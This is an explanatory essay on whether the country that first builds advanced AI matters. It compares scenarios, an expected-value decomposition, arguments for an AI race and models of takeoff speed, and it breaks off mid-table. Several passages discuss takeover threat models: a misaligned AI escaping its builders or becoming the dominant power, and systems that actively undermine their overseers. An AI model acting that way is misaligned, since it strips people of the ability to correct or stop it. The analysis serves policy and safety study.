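# How Much It Matters Which Country Builds Advanced AI First, Scenario by Scenario

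## What does it mean to ask whether the builder's country matters?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes mostly from the United States and China. Many politicians, company heads and analysts believe that whichever country builds the most capable AI first will gain a lasting advantage. US president Donald Trump has put it as "whoever wins AI, wins". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line, then argues against such a race. Adam Segal, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, is more guarded. He argues in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) that AI will probably affect geopolitics a great deal, but that how it does so depends on the path the technology takes.

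Nobody yet knows how advanced AI will develop. It might improve very quickly or slowly once it reaches human level. Its builders might keep or lose control of it, and rivals might copy it within months or never. The builder's country could be decisive in one of these futures and nearly irrelevant in another.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks, such as writing, programming or planning, at least as well as competent people. Exact definitions differ. Rendall and colleagues define it as matching the most competent humans on most tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as matching or exceeding human performance on all or almost all tasks. Two countries could therefore announce AGI years apart and each be right by its own definition, and a few researchers hold that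 it already exists. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, according to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 6*. A coarser division, in which fast means days to months and slow means years to decades, is more useful for comparing countries, because a government can pass laws, sign a treaty or copy a rival's design in several years but can do very little of that in several weeks. The usual argument for a fast takeoff relies on recursive self-improvement,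 in which AI does the research that produces its own more capable successors.

An AI is aligned if it has the goals its builders meant it to have, and misaligned if it has others. An AI can be misaligned without anyone meaning harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in that place.

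Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold and covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. People can switch off a weak misaligned system, and someone could deliberately instruct an obedient one to escape.

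A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, quotes Bostrom as describing advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A singleton is a world with a single decision-making power at the top that no rival can challenge. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, such a power can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. In a multipolar world, several powers hold comparable AI and none dominates.

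A country with a decisive advantage may decline to use it to form a singleton. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it.

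### Four scenarios

Four scenarios cover most of what people mean by a country being first. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether anyone controls it.

| Scenario | Speed | Control | Who ends up with the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeoff | Usually fast | People lose control of the AI | The AI, or no one |
| Aligned singleton | Too fast for rivals to catch up | The builders keep control | The state or group that commands the AI |
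| Multipolar slow takeoff | Slow, with rivals close behind | People mostly keep control | Several countries, none of them dominant |
| Narrow military advantage | Slow, or progress stalls short of superintelligence | People keep control | The same states as before, one of them with better-equipped forces |

A fast takeoff can turn a small lead into a huge one. In Grace's summary of Bostrom's reasoning, if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. If the AI does what its builders want, their state may then gain a decisive strategic advantage, resulting in an aligned singleton. If the AI does not, Rendall and colleagues warn that it might itself become the dominant power.

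A slow takeoff gives rivals time to imitate, hire away staff and steal. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's summary, observed that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, during a war, stay within one country or coalition. Grace added that even an enormously capable AI gives nobody a strategic advantage if many parties each run copies of it for their own ends, which is the multipolar case. A country could gain a narrow military advantage from less capable AI. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI, outside the most extreme scenarios, to the stealth bomber. When the United States built that aircraft, its rivals still had air forces, with planes that were somewhat worse and easier to detect.

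The scenarios can overlap or turn into one another. Control can fail by degrees, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a proposal to grade such failures by severity and duration. It also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts their institutions badly enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes nominal. The passive kind could develop gradually over decades in a multipolar world. A military lead might also widen until it was decisive, and an aligned AI might not stay aligned, particularly, as Rendall and colleagues point out, if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

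*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, and Tal Feldman, divides the future differently, by three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier, meaning the most capable systems in existence. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, though Sullivan and Feldman accept that there are intermediate answers too. They treat whether people can control the AI as a risk to manage in several of the worlds, not as a fourth question. That suits a guide to American strategy, but their world with superintelligence and no easy copying could turn out as an aligned singleton or as a misaligned takeoff, and the difference matters a great deal here. The research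 organisation RAND also has eight scenarios, sorted by how centralised the development of AGI is and by its geopolitical outcome. In one of them, which geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development altogether. None of the four scenarios in the table covers that outcome, so any careful estimate has to leave some probability for "none of these".

### Two ways a country can matter

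Suppose that either country A or country B will be first. For each scenario, let P_A be its probability if A is first, and V_A its value, meaning how good or bad the outcome would be on some scale. P_B and V_B are the same quantities if B is first. The scenario then contributes P_A V_A to the expected value of A being first and P_B V_B to that of B being first. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

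P_A V_A − P_B V_B = ½(P_A + P_B)(V_A − V_B) + ½(V_A + V_B)(P_A − P_B)

The first term is the scenario's average probability times the difference in its value. It measures the effect of differences in what each country would do with the AI once the scenario had come about. The second term is the scenario's average value times the difference in its probability. It measures the effect of one country making the scenario more likely than the other would. Adding both terms across all scenarios gives the total difference that the builder's country makes.

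An example with invented numbers shows how conduct and likelihood each contribute. Suppose there are only two outcomes. Either the AI escapes control, which scores 0 whoever built it, or the builder's state keeps control, which scores 80 if the state is A and 60 if it is B. A is a little more careful and has an 80% chance of keeping control, against 70% for B. The expected score is 64 if A is first and 42 if B is first, a difference of 22 points. Of these, 15 come from conduct (the average probability of keeping control, 0.75, times the 20-point gap in scores) and 7 come from likelihood (the average score for keeping control, 70, times the 0.1 gap in probability).

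How much the escape scenario contributes depends on where we put the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. It contributes nothing when its score is 0, but if we subtract 100 from every score, it contributes 10 points in A's favour and the other scenario contributes 12. The total is still 22, with 15 from conduct and 7 from likelihood. Only the way the likelihood part divides between scenarios has changed, so that part makes sense only as a sum over all of them.

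The two parts can also favor different countries. If A hurried to be first, and its chance of keeping control fell from 80% to 50%, its expected score would drop to 40, below B's 42, even though A would still make better use of a controlled AI. The closer the two countries are in conduct, the less haste it takes to reverse the ranking. With scores of 80 and 75 instead of 80 and 60, A would be the worse choice once its chance of control fell below about 66%. Alexander took a similar position in 2023. He thought it mattered little whether the National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter settled the disputes of a far richer future, compared with the chance of surviving to see it. Someone who expects one of the two governments to use superintelligence for permanent repression would see a much larger gap in value, and could rationally accept more risk.

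The probabilities should measure what changes because one country is first, with everything else held fixed. For example, China might be more likely to come first in a world where copying is easy, and in such a world a singleton is unlikely whoever leads. Simply comparing futures in which China is first with futures in which America is first would then attribute to the country an effect caused by easy copying.

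### Matters to whom?

Each value in the formula depends on whose interests are counted. Sullivan and Feldman openly take an American perspective. They want AI to strengthen American security, prosperity and democratic values, at home and among allies, and to extend American advantages over China. By that standard a Chinese lead is a loss almost by definition, and a strategist in Beijing could use the same standard with the countries swapped. For someone who gives equal weight to people everywhere, a transfer of power from one country to the other largely cancels out, so the builder's country matters mainly if the two differ in how well they would treat everyone or how likely each would be to lose control of its AI.

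The citizens of the country that builds advanced AI first may not benefit. If the AI escapes control, they are in danger like everyone else. If it stays under control, an elite group or a single person could hold the power it gives, and Bostrom's warning about a decisive technological advantage covers both cases as well as control by a state. Citizens of a rival country have more reason to fear domination, but they might still prefer a careful foreign builder to a reckless one at home.

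People in third countries may care less about which of the two powers leads than about whether one leads alone and on what terms other countries get access to advanced AI. Sullivan and Feldman expect that an American monopoly on superintelligence would make many countries uneasy. Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union might never catch up if advanced AI speeds up its own development, and that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Third countries also have a stake in how careful the builder is, though they usually have no say in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI system may do harm outside the country where its developers built or trained it.

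For later generations, it matters a great deal whether the outcome can be undone. Bostrom observes that when an ordinary state goes bad, rivals may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and freer societies elsewhere may serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely. Extinction could not be undone at all. A military lead that rivals erase within ten years may matter enormously to people alive at the time but hardly at all to their great-grandchildren, unless a major war breaks out during those years.

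## What does the claim that the winner takes all assume?

The claim that the first country to build advanced AI will win can mean that it could disarm or dominate every rival, or only that it would have a large advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the stronger claim in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country that built it one to three years before its rivals might then be as far ahead of them as the American-led coalition was ahead of Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that even nuclear weapons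 would not protect the losing side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, made a similar argument to Congress in November 2024. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, as quoted by the news site MeriTalk, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for this threadbare.

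The AI company Anthropic makes a more limited claim in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026). It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but only if they tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Such a lead, it argues, would let democracies shape the rules and norms for AI. However, Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects an ongoing contest over the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and each country's political stability. It thinks China could even lead overall with slightly worse models if it used and exported them better. Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

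American politicians tend to leave out such qualifications. In September 2026 Treasury secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, and he repeated his line about whoever wins AI, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (AsiaOne, 2026).

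### How competition became a race

American officials and executives spoke of an AI race for years without making clear what the winner would get. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, gives several examples. In 2020 a House Armed Services Committee report recommended that the United States focus on winning "the AI race". In 2021 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China or someone else move ahead faster. These statements could all have referred to ordinary economic competition.

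Mateusz dates the change to 2024, when Aschenbrenner's essay and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* spread the idea that the first country to build powerful enough AI could decide whose values prevail in the long run. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. The Commission called for a Manhattan Project the same year.

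In February 2025, Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite in Washington for outcompeting China, when neither the administration nor Congress planned to regulate AI companies much. Later that year, the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. In June 2026, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried about China eroding the US lead.

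The race with China has become a standard argument against slowing AI development, even among politicians who want some rules for AI. When House Speaker Mike Johnson called for "some guardrails" in September 2026, he added that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security, AsiaOne reports.

### The assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also worked on the paper by Rendall and colleagues, find four assumptions in the case for racing:

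1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Every other country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
4. At least one other country is racing to AGI, or probably will.

Many people at the leading AI companies accept the assumption about timing. Segal writes that they expect models to keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, in which case superintelligence might arrive within three to five years.

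The assumption that AI gives a decisive advantage matters most, because without it no country can win permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. Countries compete over growth indefinitely, and one that falls behind can recover. If AI gave no decisive advantage, countries that came second would lose something, but the winner could not dominate them, and they might eventually catch up. By this standard, Aschenbrenner describes a race, while Anthropic mostly describes a competition.

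The security argument appeals to national self-interest. A government can want to avoid domination by a rival without believing that its own victory would be good for anyone else. Anyone who claims that a country has a moral duty to race must also show that the world would be much better off if that country won.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. If neither country races, each scores 3 points. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Only the order of the scores matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to dispute whether the real situation has this form. Still,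 the example shows why belief in a foreign race is so effective politically, because a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result.

Mateusz instead divides the argument into four theses: AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle; the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment; it would be good for the United States to have that advantage; and racing is still the country's best option after rivals have reacted. Advocates of racing usually argue only for the last and take the others for granted.

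Someone could accept that such AI could exist but doubt that one country could build it before the others responded. In Mateusz's main historical example, the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. An AI race might likewise leave the United States stronger than China but less safe than if neither country had raced.

How large would the advantage have to be? Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War as evidence that better technology can destroy an army. Mateusz replies that destroying an army is much easier than controlling a country, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Mateusz goes too far in calling all three complete failures, because the second Iraq war did remove the government that the United States wanted to remove. But the United States could not settle the country's politics as it wished in any of the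 three, despite its enormous military advantage. Mateusz also gives the more extreme example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted contact. Outsiders could easily kill them all, but could not impose a way of life on them by morally acceptable means. The example is weaker than it looks, because outsiders also have little reason to try. A ruthless state would need a smaller lead than a scrupulous one to get its way. An obedient robot police force, which Aschenbrenner also expects, might make it easier to govern a country after defeating it.

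### Eight possible worlds

Whether racing makes sense also depends on three questions that Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing. Even if AI levelled off, they expect it to do excellent work in some fields and poor work in others. Rivals might copy a breakthrough by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or by distillation, which means training a weaker system to imitate a stronger one. Copying would be much harder if the best AI depended on special chips, large data centres and experienced staff. If China were not racing, it would mainly apply and imitate what others build.

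The possible answers give the eight worlds below. The last column summarizes, from the American point of view, what Sullivan and Feldman expect to result from being first in each world.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What being first is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Possibly a lasting economic, technological and military advantage |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Sole possession of superintelligence for a time, until China responds |
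| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | A short-lived advantage, though even a short period behind is dangerous |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | A brief window in which to strengthen defences or block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | A real but limited advantage, which depends on putting AI to wide use |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead and time to build on it |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Little in itself, since countries gain mainly by spreading AI quickly |
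| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Little in itself, as with many earlier technologies |

Being first could bring a lasting and decisive advantage in worlds 1 and 2. Sullivan and Feldman consider a new Manhattan Project for world 1, with strict secrecy and government powers over industry. In world 7, the same secrecy would achieve very little because rivals would copy each breakthrough anyway. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States might do better in that world by licensing its systems widely or giving them away. A policy that suits one world can waste money or do harm in another.

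Whether China races affects how hard it is to come first more than it affects what first place is worth. The United States has to spend heavily to stay ahead if China races, but can go more slowly and work on safety if China holds back. But that restraint may not last. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

We can't tell how probable it is that first place is decisive by counting the worlds in which it is. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance and hard catch-up a 40% chance, and treats the two as independent, gives worlds 1 and 2, where both hold, a combined 20%. But the two may well not be independent, because recursive self-improvement could both produce superintelligence and make the leader impossible to catch, which would make the combination more likely. Sullivan and Feldman treat a lead that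 nobody can ever close as the extreme case of world 1 and do not assume it elsewhere.

Sullivan and Feldman would add a question about control only once superintelligence is clearly within reach. They suggest that asking whether it will be beneficial or dangerous could then replace asking whether it will arrive. That seems too late for worlds 1 and 2, since a state gains nothing lasting from a superintelligence it cannot control.

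### Alexander's dilemma

Scott Alexander's argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* combines speed and control. He first supposes that AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford succeeded with cars, but Toyota became just as important as their companies. Nobody thinks a country must win a "car race" with China to keep its tanks from falling behind. In that case, a country two years behind in AI could steal the technology and catch up. The delay might matter if a war came during those two years, but seldom otherwise.

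Alexander then supposes a takeoff so fast that China is six months ahead when Americans go to bed and has fusion power and starships when they wake up. Being first would matter a great deal in that case. But the AI would have rewritten itself many times overnight, and its builders would have had no chance to correct one version before it produced the next. Alexander thinks it would almost certainly no longer be doing what they wanted. He adds that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects them to end in disaster.

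So winning is decisive only where takeoff is fast and the builders keep control. Alexander criticizes people who say that alignment needs no special attention because AI is an ordinary technology, and then say that there is no time for alignment because the race is too important. If AI is ordinary, a delay does little harm, and if everything depends on coming first, alignment is what most needs attention. He accepts one reason to race, which is that anyone who has worked out how to align AI should try to reach superintelligence before people who do not care about alignment. In that case, the builder's country matters only to the extent that it affects how good the builder's alignment methods are.

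Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, and that the builders would keep control in 20% of such takeoffs. Then there is a 6% chance that one country wins decisively and a 24% chance that an AI escapes control in a fast takeoff. No government would ignore a 6% chance that a rival comes to dominate it. But a government with those beliefs should also notice that, in a fast takeoff, the AI is four times as likely to escape its builders' control as to remain under it.

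The claim about control is the weaker half of the argument. It relies heavily on the takeoff happening in a single night, but a fast takeoff could last several months. Builders might also solve alignment beforehand, or use AI to do the necessary research during the takeoff. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher for this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024. Keeping control of a fast takeoff looks difficult, but Alexander has not shown that it is impossible.

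### Could a lead be decisive without an overnight takeoff?

Takeoff could also last longer than one night but less than several decades. If it took about a year, the leader might outpace its rivals and still have time to test each system before building the next. Aschenbrenner hopes for something like this. He wants the United States to be far enough ahead to use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of takeoff. He thinks this could work with a lead of two years, but with a lead of two months he expects fear of China to prevent any pause.

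Suppose the leader would need nine months of uninterrupted progress to get from the start of takeoff to a decisive capability, and it pauses for six months on the way. It will finish before its rival starts takeoff if the rival is more than 15 months behind. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for might be enough. The present American lead, which Anthropic puts at several months or more, may well be too short. A shorter lead could still work, though, if the early stages of takeoff were much less dangerous than the later ones.

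The leader also has to use its lead as planned. Aschenbrenner values a lead for military dominance and for safety, but each month the leader pauses for safety shortens the lead by a month. The argument from intermediate speeds therefore assumes a long enough lead, a rival that cannot steal the results during the pause, and a leader that stops when its tests go badly.

Kaj Sotala, an AI researcher, has argued that a decisive strategic advantage does not require a fast takeoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving in numbered steps, which helps show how this could be true for a country. A country at step 16 might be unable to dominate a country at step 15, while a country at step 30 could do so easily. It does not matter whether the climb to step 30 takes a month or ten years, as long as the other country stays at step 15.

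Over ten years, though, a rival has many opportunities to escape that position. It might steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five cybersecurity levels, on which only the highest would protect a company against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are at about level two or three. A rival that could not steal the technology might sabotage or bomb a data centre, especially if it believed that the leader was about to become unbeatable. The leader would also have to turn better software into weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubted that a lead in AI would quickly become military dominance. On that view, armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast anyone could make them.

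A slow takeoff might still produce a sudden military change in one field. An AI that could locate every enemy submarine and missile launcher might remove a nuclear deterrent without being superintelligent in other respects. This would be decisive only if the enemy had no time to hide its weapons better or build more, and if the leader were willing to strike. The wider argument, in which one country gradually pulls far ahead of the rest, assumes that catching up stays hard for years and that rivals fail to stop the leader by theft or force. It avoids Alexander's objection about control, because the builders would have years to correct their systems, but a lead is difficult to keep for that long.

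The remaining possibility is that a small lead grows by itself. In Anthropic's account, a company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Its models then help develop their successors, which extends its lead. Anthropic also expects political effects to widen the gap, since a clear American lead would attract allies, customers and talented researchers. A one-year lead might then become one that nobody could close, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

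The claim assumes that extra effort in AI research will keep producing gains. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down and its rivals, who can learn from its results, get closer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention evidence of diminishing returns to computing power and data, but they say more efficient algorithms might keep progress going and regard the question as open. The gains must also stay with the country that made them. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with much less computing power by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and distilling American models. It takes this as a reason to close those routes. While they stay open, much of what the leader discovers will also help its rivals, and its lead has little chance to compound.

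## How fast could takeoff be, and how long would a lead last?

A lead in AI can grow by itself only if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI could do this. Once AI systems are good enough at research, a company can run many copies of them, which gives it a larger and faster research staff. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

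The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and AI could give them the equivalent of millions more. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a researcher one day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

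Better software can be used almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats the loop in which AI improves software separately from loops in which it improves chips or helps produce more of them. A software loop favours whichever country already owns the most chips, while a loop that depended on factories would also favour countries with strong manufacturing, such as China.

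### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI can look for them?

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 a unit of research effort achieved an eighteenth of what it had in 1971. Thorstad expects AI research to get harder too. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he also argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought smaller and smaller gains in machine intelligence.

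Thorstad warns against extrapolating a steep growth curve too far. In a 1960 model, world population would become infinite in 2026 if its growth kept accelerating. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

But the chip industry did keep up its pace for four decades, by putting far more people and money into research. AI systems might supply the extra researchers for AI. Chan and colleagues test this with a standard equation from economics:

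dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means that extra research labour adds more progress, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, better software provides proportionally more research labour, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

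Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues use, estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their figures average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, roughly the present rate, AI progress would reach ten times its current pace after about 17 months.

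These numbers could easily be wrong. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so Ho and Whitfill may have credited researchers with gains that came from chips. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In the standard theory, as Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, λ is at most 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β together, so replacing one while keeping the other is not strictly valid, but a moderate error in either would change the conclusion.

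### Limits from chips and time

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how well research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with a number called σ. If σ is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and software alone might produce an explosion. If σ is below 1, the chips cap the amount of useful research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help.

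Nobody knows whether the true value is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues say that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but small experiments may be enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, took a middle position. In the model described in its *Why America Wins*, a research staff a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best people in the field, speeds up progress only 25-fold, which would still be very fast.

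Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI can practise mathematics and programming without new text, because a computer can check its answers. It can test many changes to AI software in the same way, but advances in biology may have to wait for slow real-world experiments.

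Each turn of the loop also takes time, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next. A training run alone can last three months or more. Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time. If doubling times in the model above kept shrinking by the same proportion forever, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Ord proves that this cannot happen unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. Infinitely many turns would fit into one year if the first took half a year, the next a quarter of a year, the next an eighth and so on. But if every turn took at least a day, at most 365 would fit, and a finite gain from each could not add up to infinity.

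Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects truly infinite growth, but the generation time also limits how fast ordinary growth can get. He thinks it is plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a much faster but steady rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. Some generations are already very short, as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it in seconds, but it probably could not get far that way without changes to the underlying model.

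Two researchers at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, wrote a note on a longer economics paper about these feedback effects (METR 2026). They list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might die out. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An overnight takeoff looks very unlikely on these models. A takeoff of a year or two looks possible, although the central estimate of 17 months starts only when AI can do all of the research. Thorstad's objections are strongest against the idea that AI will keep accelerating until it is as far above people as people are above mice. A much smaller and shorter acceleration could still give a country a large lead, and less evidence would be needed to make it credible.

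### Has the acceleration begun?

AI already does much of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, as chatbots that produced short snippets gave way to agents that write entire files. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic report on how much of the company's research and development AI could finish while people supervised it only in broad terms. In March 2026 the share was 1%, and by August it had reached 26%.

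More automation need not speed up progress, and there is still little evidence that it has. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. That same month, Chan and colleagues described progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, though a change that began in the summer would hardly show over such a long period. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled roughly every seven months at first but about every three months since 2024, so progress on this measure had sped up well before the summer. Ord cautions that the measure covers only a fairly narrow range of computer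 tasks.

AI could also be doing much of the research without any visible speed-up. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress at its old speed. Amodei made his claim while arguing for a slowdown, and a few months of unusually fast progress could have several causes.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's help has not yet reached the level at which progress would keep accelerating on its own, but that newer systems are probably getting close. It will be hard to tell when AI reaches that level. Ord shows that even growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month would not reveal how far an acceleration will go. He suggests that companies report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop of AI improving AI was getting shorter.

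### The arithmetic of a lead

Ord points out that at ten times the usual pace, AI would make a decade of ordinary progress in a year. Six months would then bring five years' worth, so a lead that now seems minor could become very large, though its size would also depend on what the follower does.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its pace rises tenfold. The table gives the gap that results, in years of ordinary progress.

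| What the follower does | Gap after six months | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
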